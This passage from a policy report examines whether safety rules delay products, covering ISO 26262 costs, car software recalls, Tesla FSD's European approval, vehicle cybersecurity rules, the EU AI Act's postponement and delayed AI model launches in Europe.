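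Some safety decisions lie outside both standards. Graydon and Holloway (2015) point out in the NASA report *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that ISO 26262 applies to a stability control system if the manufacturer fits one. The decision whether to fit one may matter more for safety.

### What compliance costs in time

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many months ISO 26262 adds to a project or saves. Most of the available figures come from surveys that Perforce paid for. Electronic Design's *Survey Says Safety, Security, Quality Software Dev are Top Auto Industry Concerns* (2019) describes a survey of 400 automotive professionals. Of those who named safety as their top concern, 49% said that fulfilling every requirement of the standard was difficult and time-consuming. Almost a third said that verifying and validating software took the most time, and 20% named the documentation.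 In the 2026 survey, 36% said their main difficulty with compliance was meeting the safety requirements and proving that they had done so.

These surveys show that people complain, but not how long the work takes, because they don't collect hours or launch dates or compare projects with and without the standard. Perforce also benefits if compliance looks hard. It claims in its 2026 report that teams can easily meet the requirements with a qualified tool, and a Perforce employee wrote the 2019 article.

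Academic work has focused on how to comply rather than on how much time or money compliance takes. *Analysis of ISO 26262 Compliant Techniques for the Automotive Domain*, by Kannan, Dajsuren and colleagues, reviewed 120 papers from 2008 to 2015. About half concerned early hazard analysis, and most of the rest dealt with later development. Some of the techniques are meant to save time or money, for example by letting a company reuse its safety arguments. But the review examined research results rather than how companies apply the standard, which Kannan and colleagues say needs its own study.

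The time a company takes to develop a whole car is a poor measure of how much ISO 26262 slows development, because the launch date is close to fixed. Altinger describes a schedule planned backwards from the start of production. The team first freezes all the interfaces between components, then must have all software in outline, and later must have every function working, after which it may only fix bugs. Missing the start of production can cost millions of euros a day, since the factory may already have run down its stock of parts for the old model. If ISO 26262 adds work, a company is therefore more likely to hire people, drop a feature or cut testing short than to launch later. A study of launch dates could find no delay even if the standard added a lot of work.

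Total development times seem to have been falling anyway. Altinger cites a forecast that the time to develop a car would drop from 40 months to 25 in 2013 and 20 in 2018, the years in which the industry was adopting ISO 26262. These figures were forecast rather than measured, and companies had other ways of saving time, such as generating code automatically from models. But if the forecast was roughly right, the standard did not stop carmakers from speeding up.

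There is good reason to expect savings from early work in car development, because a late change can force a company to repeat tests it has already passed. Many of these tests involve expensive equipment or driving prototypes for a set distance. An early hazard analysis that prevents one such change might pay for itself, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

The closest figures come from aviation. The National Research Council cites a survey in which 75% of respondents called the cost and time of MC/DC testing substantial or nearly prohibitive. It also reports that the aircraft maker Lockheed cut formal test costs by 80% after using a programming language designed to rule out many errors before testing. The 80% figure comes from an article by Peter Amey, whose company sold the tools for that language, but the example is still useful because Lockheed saved money by preventing errors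 rather than by documenting its tests.

### Whether safety standards reduce failures

The National Research Council's committee also looked for evidence that certification makes software safer, and reported that such evidence was "hard to come by". Its report appeared four years before ISO 26262, but aviation had used a similar standard, DO-178B, since 1992. DO-178B sorts software by the harm its failure could cause, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (none), and has stricter requirements at the higher levels.

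Airliners have an excellent safety record, and software has played a part in few accidents. But German and Mooney (2001) compared software certified to Level A with software certified to Level B and found no discernible difference in the remaining faults, many of which were serious and related to safety. The main extra requirement at Level A is MC/DC testing, which ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D. The committee concluded that such testing, at least as the companies had carried it out, did little to reveal serious defects. In the aviation survey, 59% of respondents said it rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did.

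This evidence concerns only one step in a standard. Both groups had followed nearly all the same rules, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without those rules. Level A software may also be harder to write. If it started with more faults than the other group's software and ended with the same number, the extra testing worked.

The committee was harsher about security. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars to have Windows 2000 certified under the international Common Criteria scheme, a process that continued for about three years after the product's release. For the next version, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed likely attacks during design and ran automatic checks on the code. That version had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities before it had been certified. The certifiers had examined documents about security features, but most vulnerabilities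 came from coding errors, which they never looked at. The two versions differed in other ways, and a committee member had worked on the comparison at Microsoft, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

In its summary, the National Research Council suggests that aviation owes much of its record to a culture of attention to detail and aversion to risk, which standards may help to create. But the committee advises against using the development process as grounds for calling software dependable. It wants developers to state exactly what they claim about a system and give evidence that an independent person could check.

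Eight years later, Graydon and Holloway found that little had changed. Their workshop on how to test whether safety standards work ended without an agreed definition of "work". A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether a system is safe, prevent particular mistakes that have caused accidents, train developers and keep incompetent ones out of the market, or give assessors the power to refuse a bad design.

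Each definition calls for a different test. If a standard works by keeping weak companies out, for example, a study of experienced teams would not detect its effect. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, the standards mainly help weaker teams, which are also the least likely to volunteer for a study.

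Graydon and Holloway also explain why a good safety record is weak evidence that a standard works. Careful companies may follow the standard and build safe products even if the standard doesn't make those products safer. Serious accidents are often too rare to compare statistically, and companies worry that releasing their defect data would help competitors or lead to lawsuits. Experiments avoid some of these problems, but students are easier to recruit than professional engineers, and volunteers can't spend months on a realistic project.

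There appears to be no published before-and-after or controlled study of how ISO 26262 affects defects, crashes or development time, though carmakers may have made private comparisons and a minor study could have gone unnoticed. The common claim that the standard makes cars safer therefore rests on engineering judgement and the safety record of the industry as a whole.

Assessors carry out hundreds of Automotive SPICE assessments a year, which could provide data for a study, but the results are usually confidential. Falcini and Lami, who are assessors themselves, published anonymous ratings from 13 assessments between 2018 and 2020, covering 23 projects in Europe, Asia and North America. They left out company size because it might have identified the companies. Some of the projects had to comply with ISO 26262, but the sample is far too small to show what difference that made.

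### Recalls of car software

Recall records are an obvious alternative source because they are public. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls in the United States in 2025, affecting 29.3 million vehicles. In 2011, when ISO 26262 came out, there were 597 recalls affecting 13.6 million.

These totals cover all causes, and the counts of software recalls come mainly from the trade press. Dealership Guy (2024), a newsletter for car dealers, counted recalls that involved software fixes. Digital Dealer counted 119 software-related campaigns in 2025, affecting 8.2 million vehicles. For the first three months of 2026, AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026) lists 39 software recalls affecting 7.1 million vehicles, and BizzyCar's *Q1 2026 Recall Report* (2026) lists 103 recalls in total. The shares below for 2025 and 2026 each combine figures from two sources.

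| Period | Software recalls | All recalls | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 34 | 277 | 12% | Dealership Guy |
| 2021 | 61 | 380 | 16% | Dealership Guy |
| 2023 | 82 | 356 | 23% | Dealership Guy |
| 2025 | 119 | 891 | 13% | Digital Dealer, NHTSA |
| January to March 2026 | 39 | 103 | 38% | AutoSoftToday, BizzyCar |

The sources in the table count different things, so their figures do not form a single trend. NHTSA recorded 894 vehicle recalls in 2023, so Dealership Guy's total of 356 leaves out more than half of them. For 2025, AutoSoftToday's *Weekly Recalls* (2025) put the software share at 22% by 10 September, well above the 13% in the table. Dealership Guy's figures can still be compared with each other, and they show the software share nearly doubling in nine years.

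The definition of a software recall is part of the problem. Altinger, who also found a rising share, searched NHTSA's records for the words "software" or "program" in the description of the fault or the repair. This also counts recalls in which new software works around a faulty part. As more cars accept updates, companies can repair more faults of every kind with software, so the count of "software recalls" rises even if the software gets no worse.

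The yearly figures can also depend heavily on a few companies. Over-the-air updates fully or partly fixed the fault in 2.0 million recalled vehicles in 2021, 6.8 million in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025. Tesla accounted for about 5.1 million of the 2024 figure. According to BizzyCar, a single Ford campaign in early 2026 helped raise the share of recalls eligible for such updates from about 15% to nearly 50%.

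Even a perfect count would not show the effect of ISO 26262, because the amount of software grew over the same years. According to figures Altinger cites, the BMW 7 Series contained 65 megabytes of software and data in 2007 and was due to contain a gigabyte in 2010, about 15 times as much. If software recalls doubled while software grew 15-fold, recalls per megabyte would have fallen by 87%. But megabytes are a poor denominator, because a map takes up far more space than the code that controls the brakes, and a fault in the map is much less likely to kill anyone.

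The industry also adopted the standard more or less together, so there is no obvious group of carmakers without it, and there is no clear starting date. The first edition exempted systems already on sale or in development in November 2011, and later changes to those systems brought only the modified parts under the standard. A car takes three or four years to develop, and premium models stay on sale for about eight. A premium model launched in 2012 could therefore have been on sale until 2020 with software that mostly predated ISO 26262. This gradual adoption makes the standard's effects hard to separate from those of other changes to cars in the same years.

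Differences between companies are easier to see. In the first half of 2025 alone, Ford issued more recalls than any carmaker had previously issued in a whole year, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*. Its rivals work under the same standard, so the difference in recalls must have other causes, such as the age of Ford's designs, its culture or its readiness to announce recalls.

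Crash records would be a better measure of harm, but they lack the necessary detail. When NHTSA studied lane-keeping systems, it found that the main American crash databases had no code for crashes that a failure of such a system might have caused.

Trucks may serve as a partial comparison group. ISO 26262 did not cover them until December 2018, seven years after it first covered cars, so researchers could compare how software recalls of cars and trucks changed between those dates. The two groups would differ less in their exposure to functional safety standards than the dates suggest, because truck makers could already use IEC 61508 and buy components developed for cars. Heavy trucks also have fewer recalls, which would make any difference harder to detect.

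## Approval before sale and self-certification in driver assistance

Carmakers follow ISO 26262 in both markets, but their finished cars need type approval in Europe and only self-certification in the United States. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has gone through both systems, and its launch dates are public. One product from one company can't show how approval affects carmakers in general.

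### Who lets a car onto the road

A carmaker that wants to sell in the EU applies to a national authority for approval of a vehicle type or a component. The authority, or a laboratory it appoints, tests an example against technical rules, many of which are UN regulations that dozens of countries share. An approval from one EU country is normally valid in all of them. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year.

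No American federal safety standard covers software that steers and brakes while the driver supervises, so Tesla had no specific test to certify FSD against and could release it to customers without prior approval. The pressure to make it safe came from lawsuits, Tesla's reputation and the duty to recall cars with safety defects. The American system for driver assistance therefore operates almost entirely after release.

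### Five and a half years between launches

Tesla sent an early version, FSD Beta, to a small group of American customers in October 2020, and in November 2022 made it available to everyone in North America who had bought the option. The software can drive on city streets as well as motorways, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible at all times. RDW approved the software on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026).

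| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| First American customers to Dutch approval | 5 years 6 months |
| Release to all North American buyers to Dutch approval | 3 years 5 months |
| RDW's examination of the system | more than 1 year 6 months |
| Dutch approval to the planned EU vote (15 December 2026) | 8 months |

The review took little more than a quarter of the five and a half years. RDW must have begun by October 2024, about when the first UN rule for this kind of system, Regulation 171, came into force. Older UN rules on steering allowed only narrow functions, such as keeping the car in its lane while the driver held the wheel, but an exemption for new technology already existed, and Ford used it for its hands-off motorway system, BlueCruise. Tesla may have been waiting for a clearer rule, adapting the software to European roads, or concentrating on its home market, and the dates fit all three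 explanations.

The two releases were also at different stages of development. Tesla released test software in 2020, which a European authority would have had little reason to approve. Dutch drivers got a version that had been developed for more than five more years, so the review delayed a finished product by much less than the gap of five and a half years.

RDW's timetable slipped only slightly. In November 2025, RDW said Tesla was due to demonstrate in February 2026 that the system met the requirements, and RDW approved it in April.

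### Conditions and the vote on the rest of Europe

Under the Dutch approval, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that the driver's hands are free to take the wheel, though they need not hold it. A driver who keeps looking away gets a series of warnings and then temporarily loses use of the system. Tesla must also report to the authority monthly instead of yearly, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

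The approval falls under Regulation 171, but it was at first valid only in the Netherlands, and other countries could choose whether to recognise it (Electrek, 2026). This was because RDW used the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Nearly a dozen countries followed the Dutch on their own, and Italy was the most populous to begin a rollout, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The EU committee that decides on approval met twice without voting, then moved its December meeting to the 15th.

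Much of the resistance concerned speeding. Tesla's software let drivers set it to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%, or 150 km/h on a 100 km/h road. In April, Sweden's transport administration urged the committee to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed the limit (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). France also objected, and later ran its own tests.

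Tesla gave way on part of this. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW had approved a maximum speed margin of 10% by 3 November. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the French transport minister said on 4 December that France would vote in favour of EU authorization. A rejection would cancel the national approvals already in force, so Tesla could still lose a market it has entered.

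Even in Europe, then, the authorities did not settle everything before customers had the software. Dutch drivers could use the 50% margin for almost seven months before other governments' objections brought it down. The procedure is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, complains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the committee meets in private. If the committee votes yes, the European Commission must propose changes to Regulation 171, so a vote on one company's product can change the rule for everyone.

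### What happened on American roads in the meantime

Between the two launches, Tesla recalled FSD software in the United States several times. In October 2021 it recalled 11,704 cars after an update made some of them brake when nothing was in the way, a hazard that Becker and colleagues rated at the strictest level of ISO 26262. In early 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars because the software let them roll slowly through stop signs, which Tesla had designed it to do.

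The largest FSD recall of the period covered 362,758 cars, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). On 25 January 2023 NHTSA raised concerns with Tesla about four kinds of behaviour that could break traffic law, including driving through lights about to turn red and going straight on from turn-only lanes. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis and knew of no injuries, but agreed to a recall on 7 February and promised an update within weeks. The American system dealt with the problem quickly once the regulator had identified it, but by then some customers had been driving with the software for more than two years.

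A later case took much longer. A fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 with FSD on. Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June and the next day began work on an update to the function that detects when glare or dust is blinding the cameras, the only sensors FSD uses to see the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026, 28 months after the crash. By then it had found nine such crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of them. The agency still did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

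In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, into about 2.9 million cars. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, mostly involving red lights or lanes for oncoming traffic. Some drivers again reported cars going straight from turn-only lanes, which suggests that the 2023 update did not fully fix the problem.

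It is unclear whether European-style approval would have caught these faults. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe. A tester would probably notice a car that routinely rolled through stop signs, but a fault behind a handful of known crashes in millions of cars could easily go unnoticed.

### Why the crash data can't settle which system is safer

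In June 2026 RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is far too little driving to conclude, from a comparison with the American investigations, that approval before sale has succeeded.

The 58 American incidents come to about one for every 50,000 cars over several years. At that rate, 40,000 Dutch cars would have had fewer than one incident in the two months after the approval. The United States has roughly one road death per 130 million kilometres driven, so ordinary driving over 24 million kilometres would produce about 0.2 deaths, and Dutch roads are safer than American ones. We would therefore expect a clean Dutch record whether FSD is better than a human driver or somewhat worse.

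The American figures have the opposite problem, because nobody knows how many incidents are missing. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks crashes may have gone unreported as a result. NHTSA found similar gaps when it investigated Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. Tesla's cars mainly report crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and most crashes don't. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records the end of the Autopilot investigation, which led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. In Europe the monthly reports go to RDW, which treats much of what manufacturers send it as commercially sensitive. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety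 Board, the independent American crash investigator.

The software also differs, and RDW says the American and European versions are not directly comparable. European drivers also benefited from whatever Tesla had learned from American crashes, much as American patients can benefit from a device's earlier use in Europe. Some of the European version's safety may therefore be due to the lighter American system.

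The evidence behind the approval is in dispute. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Tesla had given RDW its own published safety statistics. Reuters showed them to 11 traffic-safety researchers, and *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) reports that researchers called them misleading marketing. The Dutch minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied that its data experts had checked Tesla's analysis, and that the comparison was with recent Teslas driven in Europe without FSD.

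That comparison is better than one with all cars on the road, many of which are old and lack automatic braking. It still has to account for where drivers use FSD, since motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets. RDW has also softened its claim, from calling the system safer than other driver-assistance systems when it announced the approval to calling it "at least as safe" in June. The campaign group ETSC says no public evidence supports a safety benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

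### Automated lane keeping, where the rule came first

Europe was faster with a different kind of automation. In June 2020 the UN body for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. A car with this system drives itself in its lane, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. The first version of the rule allowed this only up to 60 km/h, on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop safely. It must also record whether the driver or the system was in control.

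The rule came into force in January 2021. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its system, Drive Pilot, that December and began selling it in Germany in May 2022. US sales began only after Nevada and California accepted the system in 2023, so the launch order was the reverse of FSD's. US federal law did not prevent the launch, but companies still had to satisfy individual states and consider who would pay after a crash.

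In 2017 Audi presented a similar system for traffic jams in its A8 saloon, when European authorities had no ordinary way to approve one. It gave up on offering the system in 2020, partly for that reason. The product existed in some form before the rule, so in this case a clear requirement probably did end the hesitation that the speed argument describes.

The early rule brought the launch forward, but it also limited the system to slow motorway traffic, and few people pay thousands of euros for that. An amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h from January 2023, but Mercedes received approval for only 95 km/h at the end of 2024. It left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in early 2026 because demand was low.

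### Cybersecurity rules and the cars that disappeared

The same UN meeting adopted two rules on software. One of them, Regulation 155, requires a carmaker to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the way it manages cybersecurity. The maker must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has analysed the possible attacks, protected the car against them and tested the protection. It must also watch for new attacks after sale. The rule combines a process standard with premarket review.

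Regulation 156 similarly requires the maker to know which software each car has and to check whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the authority must approve the change first. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or a safe state. Collingridge might have liked this requirement because it makes mistakes easier to reverse. But the approval step can also delay a safety fix. Tesla could send out its 2023 American recall update without asking permission, while its 2026 European changes needed RDW's consent. There seem to be no published figures on how long such consents usually take.

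In the EU, Regulation 155 applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to every new car from July 2024, including models designed long before. Several of these older models left the market. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman in the EU, but kept building them for other regions. Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small city car from 2011, and its long-running Transporter van. Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, said keeping the Up would have required a completely new electronic architecture.

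The rule gave older designs some relief. Until July 2024, a maker that could not have developed a car under a certified process could instead show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. But a company can't retroactively consider a threat in a project that ended ten years earlier. This kind of rework is expensive because the new requirement affects the basic structure of the product.

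The same rule can end sales of an old model and barely affect the price of a new one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new electronics cost €100 million to develop. A model with two years and 40,000 European sales left would have to recover €2,500 on each car, which is unrealistic for a cheap one. A new platform that will sell a million cars needs to recover only €100 on each, and the work costs less when engineers plan it from the start.

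Regulation 155 was only one reason for these exits. Other EU safety rules reached all new cars in the same month and required equipment such as automatic emergency braking and speed warnings. Toyota withdrew its GR86 sports car from Europe mainly because of these other rules. Volkswagen and Porsche had already planned replacements for some of their models, so part of the effect was to end sales of those models sooner.

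Porsche's worldwide deliveries fell by about a tenth in 2025, and the company named the lack of a petrol Macan and 718 in Europe as one cause. Redesigning the old Macan had looked like a poor investment partly because Porsche expected customers to move to electric cars faster than they did. It has since decided to develop another petrol SUV.

There was no comparable wave of cancellations among cars planned after 2020. Porsche launched the electric Macan in January 2024 and sold it in the EU under the new rules. It was about two years late, mainly because of wider software problems at the Volkswagen group. Compliance may have added work, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

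Buyers could no longer get the Volkswagen Up, a cheap car, and it is unclear how much security they gained in return. No published study appears to compare attacks on cars before and after the rule. The average new car probably became harder to hack simply because manufacturers stopped selling the oldest designs, but the cars already sold with those designs stayed on the road.

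## What AI safety requirements have done to release dates so far

Europe's cybersecurity rule for cars covered models designed years earlier, and several of those left the market. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts most existing products. Its effect on new ones is still unknown, because a law postponing its main requirements took effect six days before the first of them was due to apply. Nearly all the evidence on AI release dates therefore concerns other rules, mainly the GDPR, or delays that companies chose themselves.

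### What the AI Act requires before sale

An AI system can count as high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, grading exams, judging creditworthiness or identifying people by their faces. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as dosing software in an infusion pump. Cars fall outside most of this part of the Act because the EU plans to write similar requirements into its vehicle approval law.

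A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would first need a risk management process, in which it lists the ways the software could harm applicants, reduces those risks and tests the result against measures chosen in advance. Under the data governance duty, it would check whether its training data represent the people who will apply and whether the data are biased, for example because past recruits were mostly men. Its technical documentation must contain enough information for an authority to judge whether the system complies. For human oversight, a recruiter must be able to understand a ranking, spot a mistake, and overrule the software or switch it off.

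The system must then pass a conformity assessment against all these requirements. For most uses on the list, the company does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems need an outside reviewer, called a notified body, to do it. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment the product already needs, with the AI requirements added. For the break-even rule, this means most stand-alone systems would face added work but no wait for a reviewer.

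The law sets few numerical thresholds. It requires "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives a developer little more guidance than Article 25 of the GDPR does. European standards bodies are supposed to write harmonised standards, technical documents that turn each duty into procedures and tests. A company that follows them is presumed to comply.

### Why the dates moved

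The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. The main reasons it gives are that standards were not ready in time, guidance was late and governments were slow to set up national authorities. It also says that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates.

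| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each country opens a "sandbox", where firms can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| EU enforcement of the model duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

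There can be no outcome data yet, because nobody has had to meet these duties. The postponement suggests that EU lawmakers agreed with Stern, who found that American device approvals sped up after the FDA published what it wanted to see. But that was a political judgement, and nobody measured how much delay the missing standards would have caused.

Some firms have probably paid for compliance already. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. A company that needed a year to prepare for the original deadline would have started by August 2025, over three months before the proposal. A rival that did nothing got 16 more months to comply. As with the GDPR, this early work will make the law's measured effect smaller than its true effect.

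The rules for older systems could also distort the record of release dates. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. This avoids losses like those the car rule caused, but it gives a company with a nearly finished product a reason to launch by 1 December 2027. Afterwards, the company has a reason to delay improvements that would count as a significant change, which is a drawback for software that developers would otherwise retrain every few months.

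Products that need outside assessment may also face a queue. Notified bodies that already assess products under sector laws, such as those for medical devices, are allowed to assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends in January 2028, six months before the duties on AI in products begin. Unless enough bodies are fully designated by then, manufacturers could face the same shortage of assessors that slowed European device certification.

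The amendment reduces some of the work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that simplified documentation, previously for small and medium-sized firms, now extends to companies with fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in annual revenue. The Commission must also ask for unified standards so that, for example, a device maker can follow one set for both the AI Act and device law.

### The duties that already apply to AI models

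Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The duties also apply to developers outside Europe who place a model on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

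None of these duties requires the developer to wait for permission to launch, but it now risks losing access to the market afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Compliance is patchy. When the enforcement powers began, the research group AIAL had assessed 39 public summaries of training data and found 20 others missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the example of OpenAI, which had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, one summary may cover both, so some of the gaps may be lawful. Where a summary is missing, the duty didn't hold up the release, so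 these cases provide no evidence of how much compliance delays releases.

The Commission has started to use its powers, but only to ask questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how they changed their safety practices in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

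### Late launches in Europe

The best count of late launches is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares each model's American launch with its launch in the EU and the UK.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases late or withheld | 11% | 7% |
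| Meta's releases late or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days (web app of Claude 3 Opus) | none |

The two overall percentages equal about 41 and 26 releases, which suggests that the study's total of 68 cases counts a model twice if it was late in both places. The study attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a lack of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

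Nearly nine in ten releases therefore reached the EU on time, and a delay could be partial. Developers in the EU could build on Claude 3 Opus through its programming interface from the first day, but the web app wasn't available there for ten weeks. Like the counts of deleted apps, this count gives every item the same weight, however few people used it.

Data protection was the main legal barrier, especially for companies that had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its data cover only the first ten months of the Act's duties on models, before the Commission could enforce them.

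The method measures how far a European launch lags behind the American one, so it can't detect a rule that delays a model everywhere. A company that spends an extra month on the EU's required tests and then launches worldwide on one day has a European lag of zero. This limitation matters more for the AI Act than for the GDPR. A developer would normally test a model once for all markets, so safety testing is more likely than a dispute over European users' data to delay the launch everywhere.

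### Which law gets the blame

Companies and reporters have linked late products to three EU laws. In its summary of that year's cases, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give rivals fair access. It isn't a safety or privacy mandate of the kind examined here, so Apple's delays are little evidence of whether such mandates slow releases.

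The AI Act is unlikely to have caused delays in 2024, because none of its duties applied before February 2025. OpenAI could have been acting early out of caution, but GovAI's finding does not support that explanation. Of the three laws, only the GDPR has both been in force for a long time and had its cases counted.

Products built on AI models, which GovAI did not count, also reached Europe late. Google launched AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, in the United States in May 2024, while Europeans still saw ordinary links. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened to Americans in December 2024 and to Europeans in late February 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Meta's social media app Threads took five months to reach the EU in 2023, probably for privacy reasons. Threads isn't an AI product, which suggests that some of the delay has more to do with Meta's use of personal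 data than with AI.

These explanations come largely from the companies, which may have other motives. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers believe that American firms are deliberately slowing launches to undermine the rules. GovAI also relied on public sources to judge the causes and calls its judgements tentative.

ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing its "unpredictable" regulation, but planned to release them in the UK. The wording of the law can't explain the difference, because the UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. GovAI attributes it to EU authorities enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to training. Stern found that unclear rules had the same effect on medical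 devices. Meta may also have seen more to gain from putting pressure on Brussels than on London, and the count can't separate the two motives.

Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the data reached the EU or the UK late. By then, regulators had clarified some of the rules, and the companies had become more commercial, with larger legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere. Either change could explain the drop in delays. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, still wants lawmakers to consider delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

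Small developers, who are missing from GovAI's data, report more delays. In a survey by ACT | The App Association, a trade group whose sponsors include Apple, nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK said that regulation had delayed their launches, as did 44% of American developers. Even if every answer is accurate, European rules could explain only the gap of about 16 percentage points, and the survey doesn't separate AI safety rules from other regulation.

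### What Italy's suspension of ChatGPT cost programmers

How much a delay harms users depends on how much they would have gained from the product. At the start of April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority blocked it because the authority saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and Italians regained access about four weeks later. The sudden loss of access gave researchers a rare chance to compare Italian programmers with those elsewhere, though it doesn't show what a review before sale would do, because the block came after release.

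*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early draft that its researchers have since replaced, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Output here means the chance that a programmer with a listed employer published a new version of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. The effect had gone by the third business day. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did the output of programmers without a listed employer.

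The revised paper has a larger sample and a much less dramatic result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall output didn't change significantly, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The chatbot may have given beginners faulty code that took time to correct, or it may have distracted them.

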